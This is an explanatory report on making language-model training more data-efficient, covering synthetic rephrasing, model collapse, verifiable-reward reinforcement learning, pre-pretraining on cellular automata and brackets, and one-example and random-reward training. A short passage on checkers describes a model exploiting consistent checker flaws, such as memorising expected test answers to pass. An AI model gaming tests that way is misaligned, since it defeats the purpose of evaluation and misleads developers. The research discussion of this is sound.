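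Another option is to split the same text into different tokens on each pass. Chai and Xiong found that this raised the loss with four or fewer passes. At 16 passes, it lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte and removed most of the damage from overfitting.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

These experiments are tiny by commercial standards. The estimate of 5.17× comes from datasets of at most 1.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set is 20,000 times as large. Kim and colleagues predict a constant saving because their fitted curves have similar exponents, but each curve has only four points, and for the new recipes every point is itself an extrapolation. Slowrun uses only one dataset size, so its results can't show how the saving changes with scale. Q Labs calls this an open question.

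The benefit of the first few extra passes should carry over well to large models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 20 unique tokens for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters, far more than the models in these experiments that overfitted badly. For four passes over its dataset, z is 0.15, and by Chai and Xiong's fit, repetition raises the loss by about 0.003 bits per byte. If their constants hold for such a model, four passes over 33 trillion tokens would be nearly as good as one pass over 132 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes this gain.

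The larger savings need far more compute than anyone has. Each model in Kim's best ensemble had seven parameters per unique token and made 16 passes over the data. An ensemble with the same proportions for 33 trillion tokens would have five models with 231 trillion parameters each. Training it would take about 3.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, it would reach that level in about six years. Ensembles that need less compute, such as q0, could make this possible sooner, and a developer might get a useful part of the gain from smaller models.

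It is also unclear how much the lower losses improve the models' abilities. Models trained on only 100 million tokens are too weak for most tests. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description, Xu's largest model scored 28 to 29%, while guessing scores 25%. Strong weight decay might also make a model worse at remembering rare facts, because it gradually removes what the text seldom repeats, and simple science questions don't test this well.

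Developers who run short of text can also use their compute in other ways. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, a 2026 study, treats regularisation and ensembles as alternatives to an early stage of training on data other than natural language, because all three are ways to use compute once the text has run out.

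## Using compute and experts to make new training data

Repetition, regularisation and ensembles get more out of a fixed collection of text. Developers can also enlarge the collection by having models rewrite documents or generate solutions to problems, and by having experts write what the models cannot. The benefit depends on whether the new material contains information the model lacked, and on whether a model with limited computing power could have worked that information out itself.

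### Rewriting existing text

Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated. For example, a model learns separately from a paper that introduces a new kind of network and a program that implements it, and may never connect the two. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, developed a way to turn such connections into extra training text.

The team starts with a model pretrained on the available documents. A search program finds pairs of documents on similar subjects, and the team trains the model further to predict the second document in each pair from the first. This teaches the model to write a companion to any document. It writes companions for documents drawn at random from the original collection, and the team trains a new model from scratch on the real and synthetic text together.

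The companions are not paraphrases. From a forum post comparing coffee houses in San Diego, the generator wrote an essay about espresso machines and a promotional article praising a café that the post had criticised. Yang and colleagues explain the benefit by supposing that related documents d₁ and d₂ both express some underlying concept c. Then

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁)

where the sum runs over all possible concepts. To predict d₂, the generator has to infer the concept behind d₁, which ordinary pretraining does not require. Almost no information enters from outside the collection. The only exception is the small ready-made model that measures how similar two documents are. The method works because transformers are poor at making connections for themselves. A transformer trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A, so text that spells out the relation helps.

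The team measured the gain against a baseline trained on 20 passes over a fixed supply of real text. A second model trained on the same number of tokens, but with synthetic text replacing some of the repeats. A third model had far more real text. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026) extended the comparison from 3 billion to 6 billion parameters. The table shows the gains over the baseline in average accuracy on six sets of questions.

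| Parameters | Real text, total training (tokens) | Synthetic tokens | Gain from synthetic text (points) | Gain from more real text (points) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 10 billion, 200 billion | 75 billion | 2.32 | 5.54 | 42% |
| 3 billion | 50 billion, 1 trillion | 125 billion | 0.84 | 1.73 | 48% |
| 6 billion | 50 billion, 1 trillion | 250 billion | 1.32 | 2.26 | 58% |

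Yang summarises the best result as up to 60% of the gain from 20 times more unique data. In the larger runs, the third model actually had about ten times the baseline's unique data (482 billion tokens) and went through it twice, but this matters little because a second pass is worth nearly as much as fresh text. More importantly, synthetic text helped less with prediction. On held-out web text, it lowered the 6-billion-parameter model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) by 0.06, while more real text lowered it by 0.21, so by this measure synthetic text recovered less than a third of the gain. The team also used the same training settings for every run, so it did not tune the baseline for heavy repetition.

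Synthetic text contains more factual errors than real text, though better generators make fewer. Automated fact-checking found errors in 15.1% of documents from the smallest run, 6.5% of documents from the 6-billion-parameter generator, and 1.8% of real documents.

Commercial developers mostly use a simpler method called rephrasing, in which an existing model rewrites one document at a time as, say, a lesson or a set of questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data company DatologyAI, tested rephrasing on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The largest needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the accuracy that an identical model reached after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web collection. Part of this 7.7-fold reduction in training tokens comes from better source documents, because DatologyAI rephrased carefully selected pages and RedPajama is lightly filtered. Compared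 with the synthetic part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, which also comes from selected pages, the reduction was 2.7-fold.

Rephrasing seems to work mainly by changing the form of a text. A rewriter with 3 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 8 billion, so the rewriter's knowledge contributed little. Training on a model's continuations of web pages was hardly better than repeating the pages. Combining documents can also help, but only if they are related. *WRAP++* (2026) found that questions based on linked pages improved training. When pages were paired at random, the generator invented connections and the questions helped little.

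Synthetic text now makes up a large part of some training sets. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text, for a family of models whose largest member was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Researchers outside companies have smaller collections. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested prompts, generators and source texts separately, then introduced FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens. Published token counts can therefore greatly overstate how much human writing a model was trained on.

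Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much real text can be replaced by rephrasings. They reused their earlier setup of 200 million tokens and a 300-million-parameter model with well-tuned weight decay. Adding 32 rephrasings of each document lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real data, after which the gain levelled off. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, raised the figure to 1.64. The best method, which cut the original into pieces and inserted explanations of how each part leads to the next, raised it to 1.80. These gains add to those from ensembles. However, the synthetic text came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from a far larger collection. Kim and colleagues expect similar gains from a generator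 trained only on the same data, but this was too expensive to test.

Rewriting may be most useful for small specialist collections. Yang had a model list the people, places and ideas in each article of a collection totaling about a million tokens, then write about how they relate to one another. An article with 20 items contains 190 pairs, so a short text can produce a lot of varied material. Accuracy on questions about the articles kept rising up to 455 million synthetic tokens, and rose much more slowly with plain paraphrases. A weaker generator gave lower accuracy but the same rate of improvement, which suggests that the trained model was learning from the articles and not just from the generator's knowledge.

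### Model collapse

A common objection is that models trained on the output of other models get worse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues used the term "model collapse" for what happens when each model in a chain trains only on text generated by the previous one. Rare patterns disappear from the text, so common ones make up more of it. If a fact appears in one document in a thousand, a sample of a thousand generated documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. Once it is missing, no later model in the chain can learn it.

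In Shumailov's simplest case, each model fits a bell curve to n examples by estimating their average and variance, or spread, and then generates n new examples for the next model. The usual estimate of the variance is on average (1 − 1/n) times the true value, so with 100 examples the expected variance halves in about 69 generations. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), the variance shrinks to zero and every example ends up the same. Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that language models similarly end up putting all the probability on a single outcome if the loop includes no real text.

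Keeping the real data changes this. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, and let σ² be the variance of the examples. If new synthetic examples replace the old ones, every generation adds an error with variance σ²/n, so after t generations the total is tσ²/n and keeps growing. If they join the real examples and all earlier synthetic ones, the newest batch is only 1/t of the data, and the total becomes

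(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

This never exceeds 1.65 times σ²/n, however long the chain. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise found that generative models no longer collapse when synthetic data accumulate alongside real data.

The error in this example is still larger than with real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the same problem in more general settings, where accumulating too much synthetic data makes the final model worse. Some researchers call any such loss collapse, while others reserve the word for errors that grow without limit. This difference explains part of the disagreement over whether mixing in real data is enough to prevent collapse. However, at least one theoretical study finds that collapse can persist in mixed data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that biased estimates speed up the decline.

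The rewriting experiments of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence about what developers do in practice, and they show gains. In each of them, the generator worked from real documents and the real text stayed in the training mix. The share of synthetic text still had to be chosen carefully. In the trillion-token runs, Yang settled on 12.5% for the smaller model and 25% for the larger. But these experiments cover only one generation of rewriting, so they don't show what happens when each model's output helps to train many successors.

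Developers also collect synthetic text unintentionally as more of the web becomes machine-written. Xie and Hu describe watermarks that would make this text easier to filter out, and recommend watching for early signs of collapse, such as less varied wording and worse performance on rare subjects. Developers can also keep web pages collected before chatbots were common. Accidental collapse therefore looks avoidable, although filtering leaves developers with less new text.

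### What processing can and cannot add

Information theory sets a limit on all these methods. Let X be the facts about the world that matter for a task, D the training data and Z the trained model. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If the model's only contact with the facts is through the data, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

This is the data processing inequality. Rewriting cannot supply the result of an experiment nobody has run, facts about an event that happened after the data were collected, or a local custom that no document in the collection describes. A generator can guess, but checking the guess requires another source. When one model rewrites text for another, D has to include whatever the first model learned from its own training data.

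Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use the inequality to explain both collapse and success. A model that trains only on its own output can at best keep the information it has, and in practice sampling errors lose some of it. If an outside signal S, such as a measurement or an expert's judgement, also affects training, the limit rises:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S | D)

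The last term is the information in the signal that the data don't already contain. Synthetic data can keep improving a model as long as this term stays above zero.

This account is incomplete for subjects such as mathematics and chess, where the answers follow from known rules. Once the rules are in the data, a reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing more from a proof checker or from playing games. Yet AlphaZero became superhuman at board games without learning from human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the usual measures of information fail here because they assume a learner with unlimited computing power.

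Their alternative, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area under the loss curve above its final value, which is large when a model keeps finding new patterns long into training. Random digits score low because they contain no patterns, and a repeated phrase does because a model learns it at once. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules for switching squares on and off produce shapes that travel and collide. A learner that cannot calculate every step can still learn how the shapes behave. Running the rules therefore produces something useful to that learner, even though one with unlimited computing power could have deduced it all.

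Epiplexity may also explain why Kim and colleagues got their best results when they put the original document after its rephrasings. Reconstructing a detailed text from a simpler version is harder than simplifying it, so the model may learn more from trying. But as Finzi and colleagues stress, epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure will help with a particular task.

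### Many attempts and an automatic check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model usually makes many attempts at each problem, perhaps 64, and the results are checked automatically. In the simplest version, called rejection sampling, the developer discards the failures and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes reinforcement learning in this sense as a way to make synthetic data, because the developer uses compute and a checker to find good examples and then trains the model to predict them.

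Full reinforcement learning also uses the failures. When it adjusts the parameters, it weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward for the problem. If 4 of 64 attempts succeed and success earns 1, the average is 0.06, so each success has a weight of +0.94 and each failure a weight of −0.06. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

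The model must therefore already succeed some of the time. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 47% when p is 1 in 100, but only 0.6% when p is 1 in 10,000. At the lower p, it would take about 6,900 attempts to have an even chance of one success. To raise p, developers can start with easier problems or first train the model on human solutions. Patel argues that this is why AI companies need so much expert work in every field they want a model to master.

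The checker's right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information on average, and only about 0.08 bits when the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. But the verdict can pick out a successful solution thousands of tokens long, with a combination of reasoning steps the model rarely produces. Most of the training text comes from the model's computation, and the checker shows which parts to trust.

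Mistakes in the checker matter most when they are consistent. Random errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a model can learn to exploit consistent ones. For example, if software tests cover only a few known cases, a program that memorises the expected answers will pass. Li and colleagues also describe a model they trained to judge whether answers met a user's unstated requirements. When they repeatedly retrained it on its own judgements, it became stricter each time and eventually rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed. A judge must stay fixed, or keep some outside reference, to be useful.

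These attempts are expensive. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task in one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task five times. Mechanize supplies such tasks, so it has an interest in showing that good ones are worth paying for, and its price per token is closer to what customers pay than to a developer's own cost. Other estimates for a hard software task range from about $10 to $1,000 per run.

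### Paying experts for solutions, rubrics and environments

Experts can supply knowledge that is missing from both the model and automatic tests. Most directly, they write solutions, which developers use as examples for fine-tuning. For work with no single right answer, such as a legal memo, they write a rubric that lists the points a good answer should cover, and another model uses it to score attempts. They also help build environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks, tools and a way to check the result. Rubrics and environments let a model generate and test many attempts of its own, whereas a solution teaches it one good way to do a task.

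Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, describes a case where a small amount of expert work was used to classify a larger set of medical records. Specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre worked with the data company Snorkel AI to find patients with HER2-positive disease. They wrote eight rules for classifying the records, then refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. Software applied the experts' knowledge to the rest, and the resulting model was 93% accurate.

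The market for this work has grown quickly. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the supplier Mercor describes a shift around 2024 from low-skilled crowd work to teams of software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. Patel puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year and expects it to reach tens of billions soon. Snorkel AI's revenue rose 18-fold in a year, according to Yao, and investors now value the company at over $3.5 billion.

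Environments are a large part of the spending. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell environments. Copies of websites, on which agents practise tasks such as ordering food, often cost about $20,000 each. OpenAI has bought hundreds, which implies it spent several million dollars on them.

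These sums are small next to the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. If a copied website supports a hundred tasks, it costs $200 per task, while Mechanize estimates that training on each task takes $2,400 of compute. Mechanize concludes that developers should spend more on the tasks, since a poor task wastes the compute spent training on it. That conclusion holds even if the compute estimate is several times too high.

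Patel credits most recent progress to more and better data, and describes this expert work as highly specific. Suppliers advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings or prepare market research, and each skill takes hundreds of experts. Patel also notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy a model's outputs through its public interface but can't see its architecture or training methods, so Patel infers that data must matter most.

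The rapid catch-up is weak evidence for this. A competitor that trains on a model's outputs copies some of that model's abilities, whether they came from better data, a better architecture or more compute. Training methods also spread through published papers and through researchers who change jobs. DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash supports Patel more directly, since it credits nearly all the gains from the later stages of training to better tasks and environments. This evidence comes from only one developer, though, and doesn't cover pretraining.

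The job listings show that companies buy data for particular tasks, but not how much training on one task improves performance on others. Li and colleagues expect a simple right-or-wrong signal to generalise widely, because it rewards any correct answer and does not limit the model to one expert's wording or subject. If such skills transferred completely, companies would have little reason to hire hundreds of experts for each one. But even if skills transfer well, companies may also be paying for the last few points of reliability in work their customers care about. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to train a model on one narrow exercise and test it on something else.

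## Whether small training exercises build general ability

Some researchers report broad gains from tiny or artificial exercises, such as patterns on a grid, strings of brackets or a single mathematics problem. But if a short exercise could make a model better at everything, AI companies would have little need for hundreds of experts for each skill. To be testable, the claim must be that training on such an exercise improves performance on other tasks more than the same effort spent on ordinary data would. The comparison matters because almost any extra training helps a model that has had little.

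A higher score after training doesn't prove that a model has gained a new ability, because training can also elicit, or bring out, an ability the model acquired in pretraining. For example, a model may be able to solve an equation but ramble, stop too early or put the answer outside the part of the output that the grading program checks. Correcting such habits takes little training, but it can't take the model beyond what it learned in pretraining. A network with random parameters has no abilities to elicit, so the clearest evidence about whether exercises build ability comes from those given before any language training.

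### Cellular automata before language

Researchers call such an early stage pre-pretraining. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used patterns on a 12 by 12 grid in which each cell holds one of ten values. All the cells update together at every time step. A small neural network with fixed, random parameters computes each cell's new value from its old value and those of its eight neighbours.

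The team turned each grid into tokens by cutting it into blocks of two by two cells. Each cell has ten possible values, so there are 10,000 possible blocks, each with its own token. A grid takes 36 tokens plus two markers, so a training sequence of 2,048 tokens holds more than 50 successive grids. The language model predicts this sequence one token at a time, exactly as it would predict text.

Every sequence follows a different rule, which is not included in the sequence. The first grid is random, so no model can get below an average loss of ln 10,000, or 9.2, on its blocks. The rule almost fully determines the later grids. A model can predict them only by working out from the earlier grids how each neighbourhood determines the next value, then applying that rule to the latest grid. Memorising rules from other sequences doesn't help. Lee and colleagues also discarded sequences that a standard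 compression program could shrink to half their size or less, which removed patterns that froze or repeated. With one rule per sequence, their 164 million tokens contain about 80,000 different rules.

After this stage, the team discarded the layers tied to the grid tokens and trained the rest of the network on ordinary data. With models of up to 3 billion parameters, perplexity on web text, mathematics and code was typically 4 to 6% lower than without the automata. A 6% reduction in perplexity is a reduction in loss of about 0.06. The models also reached the final perplexity of those trained from scratch 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, measured in tokens. The automata worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of web text, ten times as much data, with 5% lower perplexity and 1.4 times faster training.

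The effects on reasoning tests were uneven. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, showed no statistically significant gain.

Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network to random values before the language stage to find which parts carried the benefit. Resetting the attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier tokens, hurt performance most. On web text, keeping some of the other layers made the model worse. After the automata stage, the network had 22 times as many attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token as an untrained network had. These heads are part of the circuits behind in-context learning. The BabyLM organisers cited evidence that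 such circuits take billions of tokens of ordinary text to form, so automata may teach at least part of this skill much faster.

### Brackets, sorting and logic

Models can also learn to connect distant tokens by training on brackets. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. In the most useful version, pairs of different types may cross, as in "([)]", so the model must track several open pairs at once. After training on these strings, a one-billion-parameter model needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the loss of one trained only on 1.6 billion tokens of English. Training on random strings, or on too many brackets, made later learning worse.

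In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of exercises, including sorting, reversing a list and removing duplicates. Each exercise improved particular skills. In a small network, bracket exercises raised accuracy from 10% to 98% at retrieving one item from a long list, and training on a simple cellular automaton helped with addition when the digits were written in reverse order. Shuffling the tokens within the exercises removed the benefit.

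On larger datasets, a model first trained on 2.1 million tokens of these exercises needed 45% less web text to reach the same loss as a model trained on the usual 655 million tokens. The savings were smaller for code (33%) and mathematics (14%). Such exercises probably help most in models like these, which were small and trained on little text.

Researchers disagree about which parts of the network produce the gains. Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers mattered most for code without comments, but that keeping the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, worked better for English. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that gains on algorithmic tasks came most consistently from attention. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) also attributes most of the benefit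 of bracket exercises to attention, but reports no significant gain from automata exercises. An exercise that helps with one kind of data may therefore not help with another.

Training on formal logic seems to improve particular skills much more than it improves prediction. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) pre-pretrained a model with 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of logical derivations, then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Its final perplexity was only 1% lower than that of a model trained without the derivations, but its average accuracy on 17 language skills, from manipulating strings to reading comprehension, was 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other model. The accuracy comparison is biased in favor of pre-pretraining, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model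 had reached 80%, which excluded any task that only the ordinary model mastered.

The largest experiments so far have found small gains that persist. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. On one mixture of data, training first on crossing brackets raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on ten language tests by 1.3 points, averaged over the longer run. The model trained on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the one without them scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The exercise used about 1% of the training compute. The average gain for the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.6 points.

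Yamaguchi and colleagues credit the gains to better retrieval of earlier tokens. The exercises made models better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage, but did not reliably improve their grammar. The exercises that helped all require the model to find a particular earlier position, such as an opening bracket or the previous state of a cell. Removing duplicates, which requires only a record of which tokens have appeared, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. Jiang and colleagues had found the same exercise useful for English with smaller models and less text, so whether it helps or hurts depends on the setup.

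### Whether better starting values explain the gains

Most of Yamaguchi's comparisons rest on one run per setting, and chance can affect results a great deal. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the bracket experiments in six languages with two tokenizers and three random seeds per setting. With their smallest models, bracket training helped in all three runs in 20 of 48 settings, hurt in all three in 6, and gave mixed results in the other 22. The gains were most consistent in English, where it helped in all three runs in seven of eight settings.

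Another possible explanation is that the exercises mainly correct badly scaled starting values. A network begins training with random numbers, and their scale affects how well it learns. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* describes a reproduction of one of Lee's experiments, using a model with 400 million parameters and about 9 billion tokens of web text. With the original settings, training on automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%. The team then reduced the spread of the starting values for the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token inside the network, from 1 to 0.02. This change alone lowered perplexity by 9.0% in the model trained without automata, and adding automata brought no further gain.

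The exercises still helped well-initialised models trained on little text. When the exercises used extra compute on top of the language budget, both automata and brackets lowered the loss at 50 million and 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion. This suggests that models learn something useful about language from the exercises, but can also learn it from their first billion tokens of text.

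When the exercises had to share a fixed compute budget with text, they never lowered the loss. The test least favorable to text had a limit of 100 million unique tokens and 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even then, spending any of the compute on exercises gave a higher loss than repeating the text. The best models had 561 to 708 million parameters, so by C = 6ND the budget allowed only two or three passes over the text, and repeated tokens still help almost as much as new ones at that stage. Exercises might compete better after fifteen passes, when further repetition can do harm. Most developers have plenty of text, however, and the exercises did no better under those conditions. A model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens gained nothing from exercises on automata or brackets.

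The team also found a weakness in earlier comparisons with natural text. Lee, Hu and Yamaguchi all treated the extra text as a separate stage and reset the optimizer, the program that tracks recent adjustments to the parameters, before the main training. In the new experiments, this reset raised the final loss, so Lee's comparison of automata with ten times as much web text probably favors the automata unfairly.

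Models also gradually forget what they learn from the exercises. Loss on automata and brackets began to rise as soon as the text stage started. Including the exercises as 5% of every batch prevented this forgetting but did not reliably improve prediction of ordinary text.

Better starting values explain only part of the benefit. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained parameters within each layer, which preserved their scale but destroyed their arrangement, and accuracy dropped sharply. Lee and colleagues tried starting values that imitated the simple statistics of a trained network, but these did not work as well as training on the automata. So a model does learn some reusable structure from these exercises. It is still unclear how much that structure helps a well-tuned model with plenty of text. Yamaguchi's results at 3 and 7 billion parameters are the best evidence that it helps, but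 the team used only one scheme for the starting values. Nobody has yet tested models of that size with the better initialisation.

### Training without any human data

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, used no human writing in training. They started with two networks with random parameters: a generator that writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a learner that predicts the bytes those programs produce. The generator receives a reward when a program's output would move the learner's parameters in the direction of its recent progress. The reward is small for output the learner already predicts well, which barely changes the parameters, and for random noise, which pushes them in no consistent direction.

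The learner never trained on natural data, yet its predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily with compute. Choosing programs at random from the same language led to much slower progress. The learner also learned to pick up new tasks from examples in its input, and after enough examples it reversed strings and looked up paired items with close to 100% accuracy.

To explain these results, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term of the Chinchilla law in two:

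L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + K/D_u^γ

D_c is the amount of information about the particular world that produced the data, such as names, spellings and historical facts. D_u is the amount of structure common to many kinds of data, such as copying, nesting and repetition. Generated programs can increase D_u indefinitely but don't change D_c. As compute grows, the last term therefore shrinks, but the term for particular facts stays fixed and keeps the loss higher than it could be with training on real text.

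This formula plausibly explains why automata and brackets help at first. Ordinary text supplies both kinds of information, so a model with plenty of text may soon have most of the shared structure it can use. Cowsik's evidence for the split is limited. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the team used natural text and DNA to choose the training settings. An exercise designed around nested grammar also gave better predictions of text and code than self-play did. But the experiment still shows that general skills can be built from artificial data alone, because the networks started from random values and never trained on natural data.

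### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Exercises for pretrained models produce much larger jumps in test scores. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics. They filled the batch with copies of a single problem and rewarded the model for reaching the listed answer. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

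The table gives the average on six mathematics tests and the scores on two sets of school science questions.

| Training problems | Mathematics average | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 48.0% | 30.2% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 52.1% | 32.4% |
| 1,209 | 35.9% | 42.2% | 29.9% |
| 7,500 | 36.7% | 51.6% | 32.8% |

The problem's content can explain little of these gains. Another problem that worked well asks for the speed of wind on a sail, and its last step is finding the cube root of 2,048. That is about 12.7, but the answer used in training is 12.8. Before any training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in 6%, so it could already solve the problem, and the training rewarded a slightly wrong answer. Almost every problem the team tried raised the MATH-500 score by 30 points or more, except those the model almost never got right.

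Training on one problem can also take a lot of compute. The model made 1,024 attempts at each training step, and its test scores were still improving after more than a thousand steps, long after it had mastered the problem. By step 1,540, it had made about 1.6 million attempts. Before that, the team had trained on all 1,209 problems to rank them, although many lower-ranked problems worked nearly as well.

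Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to better formatting, whether training used one problem or the full set. They also raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points using only an incentive to produce more varied text, with no reward for correct answers. The near-identical results from one problem and 7,500 suggest that the pretrained model limited how much the score could improve. If the training had mainly taught new mathematics, using thousands of different problems should have raised the score more than using one.

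*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any single natural one. But these gains could come from a habit, such as working step by step, rather than from new knowledge of the sciences.

### A thousand worked solutions, and games

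Fine-tuning on a small set of worked solutions can have a similar effect. In the 2025 project s1, Niklas Muennighoff, Zitong Yang and colleagues chose 1,000 difficult questions and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these solutions in 26 minutes, using 16 H100 chips. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the team made it think for longer before answering. Training on the full pool of 59,000 questions gave 53.3%, which is one more correct answer out of 30 than the 50.0% score.

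LIMO, by Yixin Ye and colleagues (2025), fine-tuned the same base model on 817 carefully selected solutions and scored 57.1% on the same competition. An older Qwen model of the same size, fine-tuned on the same solutions, scored only about 10%. Ye and colleagues concluded that a few good examples are enough to elicit mathematical ability when a model has already learned the relevant mathematics in pretraining, and the difference between the two models supports this. In both projects, stronger models wrote many of the solutions, so the examples also carry information from those models, and the compute behind even 1,000 examples is large because it includes what went into the stronger models.

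Games are a better test of transfer because they contain no worked mathematics. *Play to Generalize* (Yunfei Xie et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images on Snake and a puzzle about rotated objects. The model's average score on three tests of visual mathematics rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. *SPIRAL* (Bo Liu et al., 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by having it play a simplified form of poker against copies of itself. The paper reported improvements of 8.6% on mathematics and 8.4% on general reasoning, larger than those from fine-tuning the model on 25,000 records of expert play.

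Poker rewards a player for listing the possible cases and weighing their probabilities, so the model may have learned to reason this way more often in other subjects, which would be real transfer of a habit. But both studies used Qwen models already trained on a lot of mathematics, and neither result shows that a game can teach a model mathematics it had never learned.

### Random rewards and repeated attempts

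The evidence hardest to reconcile with the claim that such training builds ability came from *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Rulin Shao and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Even for Qwen, the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, a newer test.

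Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something already in the model. One possible cause is clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much a single training step can change a token's probability. Clipping can favour whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen tends to reason in computer code, which helps with mathematics. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to explain the improvement, which they attribute to the model's general strength.

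A third possible explanation is that the model memorised test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that a different prompt can substantially change Qwen-Math's score before training. Both concerns weaken the one-problem result too, because its largest gain came from the same test and the same family of models. But Wang and colleagues also reported improvements with a Llama model, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all the gains.

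Researchers have since used random rewards to find out what a model can nearly do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies correct and random rewards to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. The earliest versions barely improve with either. Later ones improve with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. After still more pretraining, some runs with random rewards reach high accuracy. In the middle period, the model seems to have the necessary knowledge but can't yet use it reliably. Correct rewards then help in a way that random ones can't, even if they add no new facts.

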